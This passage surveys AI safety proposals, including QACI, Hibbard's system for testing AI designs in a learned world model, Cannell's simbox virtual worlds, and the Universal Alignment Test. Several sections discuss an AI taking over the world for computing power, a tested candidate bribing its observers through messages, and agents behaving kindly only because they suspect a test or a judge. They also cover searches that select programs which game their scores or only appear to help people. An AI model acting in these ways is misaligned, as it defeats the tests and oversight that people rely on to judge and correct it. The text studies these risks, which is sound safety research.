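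Copies don't protect against a mistake that they all make. A bad idea that appeals to the researcher in one week will probably appeal to the same researcher in the next, especially when it is written in their own words. Copies will pass on notes that persuade them, whether or not the notes are true. Leake conceded to an early critic that a harmful idea could take over the whole network, and had no answer except that it seemed unlikely. The researcher could reduce the risk by asking some copies to criticize the notes and others to start again without them, though there is a limit to how much copies of one person will disagree.

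Critics also doubted that someone who forgets everything each week could achieve much in research. The one-gigabyte file can hold roughly 170 million words, but someone who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours gets through only 600,000, or about 0.4% of them. The notes would have to be short enough to leave time for new work, and some skills take years to acquire however good the notes are. The file can also hold software that earlier copies wrote, and Leake was open to longer intervals and larger groups of researchers. A team with six months could do far more than one person with a week, but a longer interval reaches further into a future where other people's AIs are more capable, while a chain of short ones keeps returning to the same week. Shorter intervals therefore seem safer but likely to produce worse research.

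Researchers who find a readable question in the file will also know that their week never really happened. Leake compares them to fictional characters who realise that somebody is writing them. Leake thinks the sensible response is to help the author's world, because it matters more than the fictional one. Leake claims to be able to do this and thinks other people could too. This is a lot to ask of someone who still has a family and plans, and the makers would have to choose the researcher partly for this ability.

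### QACI and the simulated ancient Earth

Counterfactual Civilization Simulation is the plan to settle a simulated ancient Earth. Its formal-goal version would use a similar AI but define the AI's goal by the work of a whole civilisation.

| | QACI | Counterfactual Civilization Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The search infers it from the files | The makers must specify it precisely enough to run an inhabited Earth for a very long time |
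| Runs | Many short ones that call each other | One long one |
| Setting | A modern office, with AI companies nearby | An empty Earth two billion years ago |
| Reading the answer | A signed computer file that contains mathematics | A vessel full of objects, or metal tiles that encode mathematics |

The ancient-Earth plan's creator considers it safer than QACI but harder to carry out. The people building it would write down the physics themselves, so they could select a single world without using the universal prior, and hostile programs would have no way to influence the result. QACI gives up that protection because nobody can write down the physics accurately enough.

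But the ancient-Earth plan might not avoid the prior. In the original exercise, the makers know where every particle is and can copy the settlers directly. Real makers don't know this, so they would have to define the settlers through scans and other records, and then specify which people those records describe. The obvious way is to look for the simplest explanation of the data, as Christiano's definition of a person does, but that brings back the problem of hostile programs. The makers could try to avoid this by measuring the settlers in enough detail to list their particles, but no known technology comes close to doing that.

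Reading the answer is a smaller problem. The ancient Earth still has the advantage of no rival AI companies, while QACI's makers choose who gives every answer. If the search for the files worked, QACI would probably be the better plan, because it needs far less physics and doesn't depend on what a civilisation becomes after thousands of years.

### An AI that pursues a formal goal

Both plans describe a goal but not the AI that would pursue it. Orthogonal, the non-profit research organisation that Leake founded, set out to build both the goal and the AI, with QACI as its best candidate for the goal. Nobody has published a design for the AI. Companies train today's AI systems on examples and feedback, which gives them no way to set an equation as a system's goal and be sure that the system will pursue it.

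Leake wants to start with an AI that receives the definition of the score, chooses a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops. Since one command can't do much directly, the command would probably build and launch a better AI. The first AI doesn't need any goals about our world. It only needs to look for a command with a high score, which makes it easier to specify but also dangerous. Leake expects that if it could affect anything besides its answer, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for the problem. The makers would therefore have to confine it completely until it answered, then run the answer without being able to check it.

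The AI must also understand the goal well enough before it acts. Leake argues that a person can't compute the history of the universe but can still guess what a friend is thinking about, and that a more intelligent AI should make better guesses. The files that come with the definition explain in ordinary language what the mathematics is for, which makes QACI easier to interpret than a bare formula about a simulated brain. But one commenter on the dialogue thought the AI would have to be far more intelligent than people before it could do anything useful. The commenter preferred a system that starts to work at a modest level of ability, so that its makers can raise its abilities only as far as necessary.

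Orthogonal accepts a version of this criticism. It wants a goal that is right for any AI above a certain level of ability, and says the makers would have to ensure that the AI had already passed that level at launch. They couldn't check this by testing a weaker AI, because it might misunderstand the goal. Orthogonal doubted that its plan would succeed in most possible futures, and thought it might not succeed in even 10% of them, but considered it the best chance available.

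In *Orthogonal*, the organisation's founding announcement, Leake called QACI its main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. Orthogonal then produced the formalisation and the dialogue. The 2024 ancient-Earth plan borrowed from QACI, and people still debate hostile programs, but it is unclear whether anyone was still developing QACI itself in 2025 or 2026. The work could have continued in private, since Orthogonal planned to share much of its research through unlisted posts. Leake also asked people with ideas for the missing AI not to publish them, because anyone who learned how to build it could give it a different goal.

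## Running candidate AI designs in a learned model of the world

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a system that learns a model of our world, puts a candidate AI design into it, and shows people the future that the candidate brings about. They can compare candidates with different goals before building any of them. QACI's makers, by contrast, would never see the world that their definition changes, or what an AI with the resulting goal would do. In Hibbard's system, people still have to come up with the designs, because nobody in the simulated world does research or sends an answer.

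### Learning the model

At each step in Hibbard's framework, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, *h*. A model of the world is a program, *q*, that gives each possible observation a probability. From the history, the system picks the single program

λ(*h*) = argmax P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*), over all programs *q*.

Here argmax means "the *q* that makes this product largest". P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program *q* would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. ρ(*q*) = 4^(−length of *q* in bits) is the program's prior, its weight before any evidence. The formula favours short programs that fit the history.

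Hibbard gives the example of a history with the observations 1, 0 and 1, and a program that always predicts a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The program gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Suppose a rival program is two bits longer and predicts the pattern 1, 0, 1 with certainty. Its prior is 4², or 16, times smaller. If we set the simple program's prior to 1, the rival scores 1/16 = 0.0625, which is lower than the simple program's 0.128. If the same three observations repeat, the simple program's score falls to 0.128², or about 0.016, while the rival's stays at 0.0625 and is now the higher of the two.

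The base of 4 keeps the total weight finite. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so programs of that length together weigh 2ⁿ × 4⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, and the weights for all lengths add up to 1. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), uses a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which allows a prior of 2^(−length). With that prior, the two-bit rival would score 0.25 and win after only three observations. The prior therefore affects how much evidence the learner needs before it accepts a more complicated world, which matters most for rare events.

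The learner can't find out how people respond to an AI by watching only people. The history has to include an AI's actions, but Hibbard doesn't want the learner to act. Instead, many separate AI agents, called surrogates, talk with people while the learner records what happens. Hibbard requires the surrogates to be safe and about as capable as a human. This is a large assumption, because a safe AI of human ability is close to what the makers of an AGI want. Makers who already had one would need Hibbard's system mainly for designs well beyond the human level.

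### What Hibbard proved about the learner

A companion paper, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), proves that a computer can find λ(*h*) in a finite number of steps. Some program always fits the history perfectly, because a program can store the observations in a table. If that program is *n* bits long, it gives the history a probability of 1 and has a prior of 4⁻ⁿ, so it scores 1 × 4⁻ⁿ. A longer program has a smaller prior and can't give the history a probability above 1, so it scores less. The computer therefore only has to check programs of up to *n* bits. Hibbard also limits the programs to finite memory, which makes it possible to tell whether each one will stop.

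The search is finite, but if the table takes a megabyte, the computer has to check about 10 to the power of 2.4 million programs. Hibbard says in his later book that this search isn't practical and that real agents will have to approximate it.

The other proposition is that the learner will report λ(*h*) accurately and do nothing else. The quantity it maximises depends only on the history and the program, and the history is over before it reports, so a false report couldn't raise its score. The learner also makes no predictions, so it can't foresee its report's effects. The forecasting AI that resisted being switched off was different, because its score included forecasts it hadn't made yet.

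This proof is sound for the learner Hibbard defines, but that learner can't exist because it needs the impossible search. A real learner would use some shortcut, perhaps another AI that guesses which programs are promising. The proof doesn't cover what that AI might do, or the program the learner reports. Hibbard's prior ignores running time, as the universal prior does, so the worry about hostile programs in QACI seems to apply here too. Since the learner keeps only one program, that program would control the whole simulated world if it were hostile.

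### Running a candidate

A candidate design has its own utility function, *u*, and a discount, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less. It values a history by

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ × max over actions *a* of Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *v*(*h*, *a*, *o*),

where the sum covers every observation *o* that might follow. The candidate takes the action with the highest value, the model draws an observation at random from its probabilities, and the system adds both to the history. It repeats this until a fixed end time. Different runs of the same candidate can turn out differently, so the system completes many of them.

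Hibbard proposes displaying the finished runs in a combination of Google Earth and Vis5D, a program he helped write that let scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and over time. Users could zoom in on a town, move forward through the years and compare several runs side by side. The system would also measure qualities such as people's wealth, health and intelligence in each run.

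The display shows the model's internal states, which the observations don't always reveal. In an example from Hibbard's book, a model with two hidden states could produce the observations 1, 0, 1 through two different sequences of states. One sequence has a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.024, so the observations have a total probability of 0.224. Given those observations, the more likely sequence is correct about 89% of the time, and the system would show it that often.

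The book also describes a mistake that such a display might catch. A company supplies everyone with an electronic companion, and the central AI behind these devices comes to understand society far better than the chief executive does. The executive gives up directing it and tells it to maximise profits. If the AI can find a way to avoid the legal consequences, it will do harmful things that most people given the same instruction would refuse to do. People who watched the simulated future first might see the company's profits rise while everybody else became poorer, and choose a different goal.

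The rarer the outcome developers want to catch, the more runs they need. To have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that occurs in 1% of runs, they need about 300 runs. For one that occurs in 0.01% of runs, they need about 30,000. That is more than anyone could watch, so they would have to use the measurements to choose which runs to watch.

### What a run can tell the makers

The candidate plans with the same model that simulates its world, so a run shows the future that the candidate expects to create. Hibbard doesn't claim that this predicts the real future accurately, but it is useful for rejecting designs. If a candidate produces a horrible future even when the world works exactly as it expects, its goal is probably wrong. A good future is weaker evidence for the design, since the real world may contain opportunities missing from the model, such as a technology nobody had invented when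 the learner was recording.

More data would improve the model, but only within limits. Hibbard's book shows that the most probable program can differ from the true one, however long the history. He argues that, for a certain class of worlds, the two will still come to behave very similarly as the history grows. His argument weights every possible sequence of actions equally, but real surrogates would behave like polite assistants, so the history would contain little evidence of how the world responds to a superhuman AI that is trying to get its way.

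The class of worlds is also restrictive because it excludes any world that can settle permanently into one of several conditions, such as one where people either survive for good or die out. Once a world has settled into one condition, its history contains no further evidence about the others. People test an AGI design mainly because they fear an irreversible outcome, but the result doesn't cover worlds where such outcomes are possible.

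### The safeguards

The candidate's model comes from observations of our world, so it might reveal that people have built a system for testing AI designs and that the candidate is inside it. Hibbard tries to make sure that the candidate has no reason to act on this information, rather than trying to hide it.

The candidate's utility function must therefore refer only to the simulated world. If it referred to ours, the candidate could put things into the simulation to manipulate whoever watched it later. If the candidate's goal concerns only the simulation, escaping into our world has no value to it in itself. The later book compares this with our own ability to know all about a simulated world without wanting to escape into it, because what we care about is in our world. For the same reason, Hibbard expects a candidate won't behave well in the test just to be let out.

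A candidate could still seek outside help by leaving a written message that offers to work for the users in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. Hibbard blocks this bribe with two rules. Nobody may view a run until it has ended, and the candidate's utility is zero at every moment after the end time. Anyone who reads the offer is therefore too late to raise the candidate's score.

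The zero-utility rule distorts the last part of each run. A candidate that gets no utility after the simulation ends has no reason to repair a dam that will break the following year, although the same design might repair it in the real world. Hibbard proposes setting the end well beyond the period people want to study. The extra time needed depends on γ. If γ is 0.9 per year, everything more than 50 years away carries only about 0.5% of the total weight, so 50 extra years should be enough. If γ is 0.99, the makers need more than 500 extra years. Hibbard's companion paper recommends a γ close to 1 for an AI that acts in the world, so that it takes long-term consequences into account, and such a design would need the longest simulations.

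### Doubts about the safeguards

Hibbard calls these "subtle issues" and doesn't claim to have settled them. He finds it hard to see why a candidate in one run would try to affect a later run, but he notes that simultaneous runs could influence each other through the people using the system.

The protection depends entirely on the candidate's motives, because a lot of information gets out. Hibbard's users can look around a whole simulated planet and read anything written there, whereas the strict version of the pebble world deleted everything except an answer that a program had checked. Chalmers's point that observing a simulated world lets information out therefore applies fully here.

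The safeguards also restrict only the candidate. A model accurate enough to be useful would contain people much like us, and over fifty simulated years those people might build their own AIs. These AIs would have whatever goals their simulated makers gave them, and nothing would set their utility to zero at the end time. They might not realise they were in a simulation, but if they did, they could leave messages for the users as easily as the candidate could.

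Before using a design that passes the test, its makers would have to replace its utility function, which refers to the simulated world, with a matching one for the real world. The deployed AI would then have a motive to influence real people, which the tested AI lacked. It might still behave as the tested AI did, because that AI had the same kind of motive towards the simulated people. But that depends on how well the model represents people and how closely the two utility functions match.

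Hibbard thinks the greatest risk comes from the system's users, who may be tempted to modify it so that it acts for them in the real world. He quotes a report on American nuclear weapons that calls people perhaps the weakest link in keeping the weapons safe, and he hopes society can apply what it has learned from managing them. If he is right, the system becomes more dangerous the better it works, because its users would learn from it which design could get them what they want.

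### What the later book changed

In the book, Hibbard puts more weight on testing because he has come to doubt that anyone can prove an advanced AI to be ethical. Its model of the world will always be an approximation, and it can't find the best possible action with limited computing power. Even the laws of physics are uncertain. His own design for an ethical AI combines eight parts, and he says a proposal this complex probably contains errors. Engineers test computer chips even when they have proofs that the chips are correct, and he thinks the case for testing an AI is much stronger.

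The book extends the system to candidates that have no utility function and choose actions they can prove will achieve a logical goal. It keeps the rule against early viewing but no longer lists the zero-utility rule. Hibbard reasons that a candidate that knows it is in a test will also know that nobody looks until the test is over, when it is too late to help the candidate. This seems weaker than the original argument, because a candidate that cared about its simulated world after the end time might offer the users something in return for running the simulation longer.

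Even if nobody bribes them, testers will see how useful the AI could be to them. In the book, Hibbard therefore wants AI developers and testers to talk openly about this temptation, and he wants the test results to be public. Publication would make it harder for a small group to choose a design that served only its members, but everyone else might also learn which designs were powerful. Hibbard believes that people will solve the technical problems and that the greatest risks are political, since companies and armies will want AIs that help them defeat their competitors.

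### Searching every possible program

Hibbard's users can compare only designs that somebody has thought of. With enough computing power, a program could try every design up to a given size. Yitz's *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power?* (2020), a question on LessWrong, describes a laptop from God that runs at any finite speed its owner chooses and shows its results after a minute. One commenter would use it to run every program shorter than *X* bits on a set of inputs for a time *Y*, and keep the one whose results came closest to the desired outputs.

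This takes time proportional to *Y* × 2^*X*, so on a real computer it is as impractical as the search for λ(*h*). On the imaginary laptop, the running time doesn't matter, and the only remaining problem is to decide what the search should look for.

Hibbard's learner does the same kind of search, but choosing a program is easy there because each one can be scored on how well it predicts the recorded history. There are no equivalent right answers for scoring an AGI design. The commenter recognised that the method was meant for modelling problems, not for choosing actions. Yitz had already asked what the "win condition" would be for a superhuman AI, and pointed out that a much larger language model might imitate its training data without producing any new insight.

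Yitz also argued that speed can't replace knowledge. To simulate a brain, the laptop's owner would need at least as much information as the brain's shortest complete description contains. The same is true of what people value. Running more programs won't supply that information unless the score contains it or specifies where the program can find it.

### Passing the test and nothing else

Suppose the score is the number of correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A program that stores the answers needs little more than 1,000 bits and gets a perfect score. Preferring the shortest program helps when a general rule is shorter than the stored answers. But if understanding the subject takes 10,000 bits, this preference selects the program that stores the answers, which is useless on any new question.

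A search can also find programs that attack the test. If the software that runs the programs has a bug that lets one of them change its own score, an exhaustive search will run that program and rank it first. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, because the search keeps whichever program scores highest.

The makers might try to avoid both problems by running every possible design in Hibbard's simulated world and scoring it on people's measured health. But Hibbard's system recognises people by comparing images and sounds from the model with descriptions of them, so a design could get a high score by filling the world with objects that the system misidentifies as healthy people. If one design in a billion did this, a team that tested ten designs would almost certainly miss it, while a search through all of them would include it and probably rank it above any design that helped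 real people. Human viewers would notice many such tricks, but if they judged the best hundred results of a huge search, they would mostly be choosing among designs that were unusually good at appearing to help people.

In a companion paper, Hibbard suggests a better score for an AI that acts in the world. He cites psychological research to argue that people can't write down their own values accurately, and compares this with translation software, which improved when programmers stopped writing rules and let it learn from large amounts of real language. The AI would similarly learn a model of each person and use it to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. It would then average the ratings in a way that gives more weight to improvements for the worst off. For example, if it averaged the square roots of the ratings, two people at 0.5 would score 0.71, while one at 0.9 and another at 0.1 would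 score 0.63.

Hibbard noticed that an AI with this score would have an incentive to make people easier to please. He therefore has the future that the AI would bring about rated by a model of each person as they are when the AI starts. He also fixes the list of people at the start, because the AI could otherwise create new ones who were happy with anything. These are good repairs, but a search would also find faults that nobody had noticed in advance.

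Hibbard admits that the model person only looks at a future and doesn't live in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He still argues that the AI won't cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction near the bottom. That seems right if the model person understands what they are shown. But they explore only a short stretch of the future through a display, and an AI seeking a high rating would have a reason to choose a future that looked good during that stretch.

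### Hazards of the search itself

A search could do harm before it returned anything. Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012) collects LessWrong discussions of harm that "may arise merely from vast amounts of computation". One danger is that an accurate model of people might contain people who suffer. Another is that a program that simulates a powerful agent, or a predictor that turns into one, might affect the computer it runs on or the world outside. An exhaustive search would run every program up to its length limit, including any that are dangerous in these ways.

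A commenter on *Computation Hazards* replied that no real search of this kind could get far enough to be dangerous, and doubted that even a galaxy turned into computers could reach 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. That many steps would be enough to run each program of about 415 bytes for only one step. The 16-byte universe from the debate about hostile programs is much shorter, but it would have to run for an enormous time before it produced any life, and the time limit *Y* would stop it first. Altair agreed that running most programs wasn't a realistic danger and said the category was mostly of philosophical interest.

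The commenter thought the danger would come from searches that choose which programs to run, as every practical search must, since nobody can run them all. A search for programs that predict people well will tend to find detailed models of people, and a search for designs that get things done will tend to find capable agents. Hibbard's safeguards would be hard to apply to those agents. His rules assume that a candidate's makers wrote its utility function, so they can define it on the simulated world and set it to zero after the simulation ends. A program found by a search may have no separate utility function that anyone could find and edit.

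## Raising AI systems in virtual worlds that hide their makers

Hibbard assumed that a candidate design might realise it was being tested, and tried to make sure it had no reason to act on this. Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience in his spare time, would rather keep the candidates from suspecting a test. His candidates are AI systems loosely modelled on the human brain. They grow up together in a virtual world, believing that they are people and that no other world exists. Their makers secretly watch how they treat each other, then use the designs that prove most altruistic.

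Cannell first proposed this in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010) and worked it out in much more detail in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". A simbox is a simulation that also serves as a sandbox, a sealed environment where engineers run software they don't trust.

### The 2010 version

In his 2010 post, Cannell imagined an AI that believes it is human and has good reason to. Most work on safe AI had instead imagined a machine that knows it is a machine, knows about people and has to choose to treat them well. Cannell's AI might think about other people roughly as we do. It wouldn't try to escape because it wouldn't know there was anywhere to escape to. Its makers could pause its world, rewind it, and listen to its thoughts as speech.

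The inhabitants were also supposed to do useful research, for example on building faster computers or copying human brains into computers. But good computer scientists would soon think of simulated worlds, and might build some. Cannell suggested delaying this by making computers in their world weaker and brains seemingly more powerful, though he admitted that too many such changes would make the inhabitants less useful. Eventually the makers would "promote" the best and most ethical inhabitants and let them learn that their world was simulated.

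One commenter objected that many humans aren't friendly to other humans. Another added that people tend to be kind to those with about as much power as themselves, which offers little reassurance if the AI will have far more. Cannell answered that the makers would control such traits, and that the sandbox would supplement other safeguards. A third commenter doubted that a discovery such as a cure for cancer would carry over from a world unlike ours. The 2022 version avoids that problem because the makers use the virtual world only to test designs and no longer rely on its inhabitants for research.

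### Growing up selfish and becoming kind

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, the full title of the 2022 post, Cannell defines an agent's alignment as the degree to which it changes the world in the direction that other agents would choose if they could. He thinks no design can start out with this aim, because a newborn AI knows nothing about other agents or what they want. It needs a simpler motive while it learns, and he proposes empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next:

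*E* = max I(*A*; *S*), over all ways of choosing the action *A*.

*S* is what the agent observes afterwards, and I(*A*; *S*), the mutual information, is the number of bits of information that *S* gives about *A*. If every action has one certain result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent that must leave a hall by one of eight doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of 3 bits. If six of the doors are locked, it has 1 bit, and a dead agent has none. An agent that maximises *E* over the long run will therefore explore, learn skills, collect resources and try to stay alive. Cannell agrees that such an agent would be dangerous if it never changed.

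The design must later switch the agent from seeking its own empowerment to seeking that of others. An agent that grows up in a society has to predict the people around it, so it will learn what they want anyway. Cannell considers this easy, but connecting the knowledge to the agent's motives is hard because learning could store it anywhere among billions of connections.

Cannell thinks evolution solved the same problem with crude built-in detectors. Babies are born with a face detector that is little more than a smiley-face detector, but it responds to real faces more than to other things. The much better face-recognising circuits that develop later are active at the same moments as the crude detector, so the brain can find them and connect them to its older instincts. He calls this correlation-guided proxy matching. With AI, the makers could raise a first generation, find the circuits that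 represent other agents' interests, and build a trimmed copy into the next generation as its crude detector. They would have to time the switch from this detector to the agent's own learned circuits well, because switching too early could stunt the agent's learning, and by the time of a late switch the agent might already be powerful and selfish.

A little evidence suggests that part of this can work. Cannell cites Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), who trained agents in simple environments to increase the options of others. He notes that their agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the problem of finding the right circuit didn't arise. Options are also only a rough substitute for what people want. Someone who wants a quiet life in one village might have to keep refusing money and authority from an AI that was maximising their options.

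In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who also looks to neuroscience for ideas about safe AI, doubts that the starting motive is so simple, because an infant can't calculate which actions will give it the most options later. He thinks that genes instead supply many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate empowerment. Cannell replied that a general learning signal is enough, and that a child learns to influence its parents' beliefs much as it learns to control its limbs. But he accepted that a full description of human drives might take thousands of lines of code, which brings his view closer to Byrnes's.

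Byrnes's point matters for the simbox because approximations tend to fail in unfamiliar surroundings. He says the human face detector really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A crude detector of other agents' interests might work on every elf in a fantasy world, but respond to something else when an AI of the same design grew up in our world.

### From a text game to the end of a world

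The simplest simbox would be a text adventure in which the agents type what they do and say, and a language model describes what happens. Later ones might resemble the block-building game Minecraft, and the most complex would be realistic fantasy worlds. The makers would begin with small societies, to see which designs stay altruistic as they become more intelligent. They would put agents into situations where one agent's gain is another's loss, and ask random panels of people to score the choices. A narrow AI could then learn to predict the panels' scores, so that the makers could score many more runs.

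Cannell argues that agents can't learn to please the judges because the agents never find out their scores. This is true within one run, but the makers keep the designs that score well, so they may still select agents that merely look kind, as could happen in a search through every possible program. The judges could read the agents' thoughts and memories, which should expose deliberate deception. This would help less with a design whose agents were sincerely kind, but only in the kinds of situations the judges had thought of.

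The most promising designs go on to a large world where human-level agents compete until one of them gains overwhelming magical power. The winner can then either sacrifice its own life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, or rule forever while they stay dead. Cannell sees this as a stand-in for a choice that a real AGI might face between our survival and its own.

The other agents can score the result as well. The makers would copy them out of the simulation, living and dead, show them the worlds that different winners had created, and let them choose which one to return to. They have a reason to choose honestly because they will have to live there. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which judges a decision by its effects on everyone except the person who made it. In a simple form, the score of a winner *i* would be

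score(*i*) = Σ *u*ⱼ(*i*'s world) − Σ *u*ⱼ(comparison world), summed over every agent *j* except *i*.

Suppose three losers rate the winner's world at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the comparison world at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The winner scores 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7, and its own happiness doesn't affect the score. The total doesn't show that the third loser would have been better off in the comparison world.

### Why a game would be enough

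Cannell thinks a simbox only needs enough physics to make its world rich and interesting, because intelligent agents learn the regularities of whatever world they live in. By contrast, the simulated ancient Earth needed exact physics, and Hibbard's system needed a model that predicted our own world.

The makers could build the virtual world like a video game, which works out in detail only what somebody is looking at. A forest could remain a sentence of text until an agent walks into it. Cannell imagines a learned simulator that can approximate any region with roughly the same amount of computation, from a cubic millimetre for a millisecond to a planet for a million years. It would also translate between scenes and ordinary language, so human writers could supply a world's history and geography and the simulator would fill in details such as blades of grass. The amount of computation would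 then depend mostly on the number of agents, not the size of the world.

The inhabitants can't have computers, but the makers still want to know whether a design is good at inventing things. Cannell proposes giving the simulated world a system of magic. A well-made system is a hard puzzle that the agents want to solve because it helps them survive. It can compress centuries of technology into a much shorter history, with spells that correspond to nuclear weapons or to copying a mind. It also gives a medieval character the kind of power that an AGI might have in our world, which the final test requires.

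All this makes the simulator much easier to build but the results harder to apply. The makers would see how a design treated wizards, and would have to assume that a design that is kind to wizards will also be kind to us.

### What a kind act would prove

A selfish agent that suspects a test has the same reason to be kind as an altruistic one. Suppose that a fraction *p* of designs are altruistic and always pass, and that a selfish design passes only when it recognises the test, which happens with probability *r*. The chance that a design which passed is altruistic is then

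P(altruistic | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

If one design in ten is altruistic and selfish ones recognise the test 2% of the time, a design that passes has an 85% chance of being altruistic. The chance falls to 36% if selfish designs recognise the test 20% of the time, and stays at the original 10% if they always recognise it. Repeating the test helps if recognition is a matter of luck, but not if something about the virtual world reveals the test, because a selfish agent will then notice it every time.

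The inhabitants of an invented world might well work out that someone made it. The laws of our physics are short, and the complicated things around us developed from them over billions of years. The rules of a game are full of separate choices about what each object does, and the code of Minecraft may be more complicated than the laws of physics. An intelligent inhabitant could conclude that such an arbitrary world is more likely to have been created than to exist by itself. Our world is also large enough to explain how its inhabitants came to exist, while a small simulation with a short history has to leave this out or fake it. In Cannell's final test, one person gains the power to raise the dead and must then choose between everyone else and themselves. This may add to the suspicion, because the situation looks rather like a test even to someone who has never heard of computers.

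A commenter made a similar argument under the 2010 post, saying that anything beyond a very simple starting point would be evidence of a designer. Cannell replied that the inhabitants' senses would be too coarse to reveal the shortcuts, and would have developed inside the virtual world, so nothing there would look wrong to them. He thinks we are probably in a simulation ourselves, but that our universe doesn't contain enough information to tell us much about what is outside. If so, the makers would only have to build a world as convincing as ours. The commenter wasn't worried about living in a simulation written by someone more intelligent, but felt sure of not living in one written by someone less intelligent, which implies that the deception should fail once the inhabitants are cleverer than the makers.

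Cannell (2022) argues that suspecting a simulation takes knowledge more than intelligence. If the great 20th-century mathematician John von Neumann had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, but more likely a farmer. Simbox agents would have no words for "computation" or "simulation". Cannell concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short life. But he expects it to need about as much computing power as our whole civilisation has, which its makers would almost certainly notice. He is writing about the human-level systems he expects to come first.

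This is a good answer to the fear that the inhabitants will escape. It is a much weaker defence of the test, because an agent that knows nothing about computers may still behave well for a hidden judge if it believes one exists. Cannell recognises this and considers religion a bigger problem for world design than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind. People have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs without any technology, and Cannell remarks that our own world seems poorly designed if it is a simbox.

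He would therefore have writers create worlds whose religions don't judge how people treat each other. He takes Confucianism and some Greek philosophy as evidence that a society without modern science can do without a divine judge. A religion with irrelevant rules would also work. In Aztec belief, for example, what happened after death depended largely on how someone died, and people killed by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise. Such a belief gives nobody a reason to be generous. But the makers can choose only a society's initial beliefs. Over a long simulated history, its members might invent a divine judge, as many of our ancestors did.

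The makers could search the agents' thoughts for signs that they feel watched. Cannell doubts that the makers would have the resources to examine every important decision in detail, but they could examine the final one. They could also give failed tests more weight than passed ones. If an agent chooses to rule over a dead world when it believes nobody will ever judge it, the makers have good reason to reject its design. A reader who assessed the 2022 post for LessWrong's yearly review thought that the simbox idea could guide safe testing even if everything else in the post was wrong. It probably could, as a way to reject bad designs.

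### Taking a design out of the simbox

Most agents would live and die in the simbox, and perhaps only their scores would leave it. The makers would then use a high-scoring design to train a new AI in our world. This AI would learn about computers, simulations and probably the tests its design had passed, all of which the makers would have carefully hidden from the agents they tested. Cannell hopes that results from many increasingly complex worlds would show how altruism changes as agents become more capable, and so predict how the new AI will turn out. For that prediction to be right, the trend would also have to hold for an AI that knows these things.

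Cannell also allows the makers to take an individual agent out of the simbox if the likely benefit is high enough compared with the risk. They would at least know that agent's whole history. But the agent would have to learn that its friends had lived and died in an experiment run by the people now asking for its help. An altruistic person might forgive this, or might decide that the experimenters were the last people who should have power. No test inside the simbox could show how an agent would react, because agents can't face that situation until they leave.

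### An AI that hopes it is in a simulation

In *A robust pointer to human values*, Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues take the opposite approach and want an AI to behave well because it may be in a simulation. Their plan, the Universal Alignment Test, developed from an idea by a researcher known as plex. Some civilisation might have the computing power to simulate our world but not have solved alignment. It might watch how the AIs in its simulations treat the people who built them, and give control of its own universe to a design that treats them well. If an AI's only goal is for an agent like itself to control the universe one level up, it has a reason to pass this test by being good to us.

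The AI doesn't have to think the story likely. Let *s* be the probability that a level above us exists, and *c*(*a*) the chance that the action *a* would win control of it. All worlds without a higher level count as zero, so

expected utility of *a* = *s* × *c*(*a*).

If kindness has a 30% chance of winning control and a takeover has a 10% chance, the AI prefers kindness whether *s* is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The simulators also don't have to share our values. An AI that guessed the simulators' values and served those instead of ours would fail, because it would presumably also pass over the simulators to serve whoever might be simulating their universe.

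The weak point is *c*(*a*), which depends on simulators that nobody can observe. A hostile superintelligence could also run simulations, and could commit to building a copy of the AI if the AI first turned our world into paperclips. The first version of the plan failed against this kind of bribe because the AI only wanted somebody to build it one level up. Green and colleagues now require full control of a universe at least as big as ours appears to be, so a briber would have to give up about as much as it could gain. They are less certain of this fix than they would like, because it depends on how a hostile superintelligence weighs the exchange.

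The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a further puzzle, which is that if the design is loyal to whoever builds it, a superintelligence that wants paperclips could hand over its universe and lose nothing, since the new AI would make paperclips there too. Green and colleagues reply that an AI that has accepted one bribe would probably accept another from the next level up, so the briber would expect it to be disloyal and wouldn't build it.

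The plan also lacks mathematical definitions of "one level up" and "control over resources". Like QACI, it lacks an AI that would reliably pursue a formal goal. One of the main dangers Green and colleagues list is that the AI might simulate distant superintelligences in detail. They now recommend merging the project with QACI, which they consider easier to carry out and "somewhat less doomy".

### Systems that have read about tests

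Companies train today's most capable AI systems on huge amounts of human text, so these systems learn about computers, simulations and AI safety tests before anybody tests them. Cannell advised against putting such an AI in a simbox. He thought that an AI trained on much of the internet might be hard to contain, and that its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

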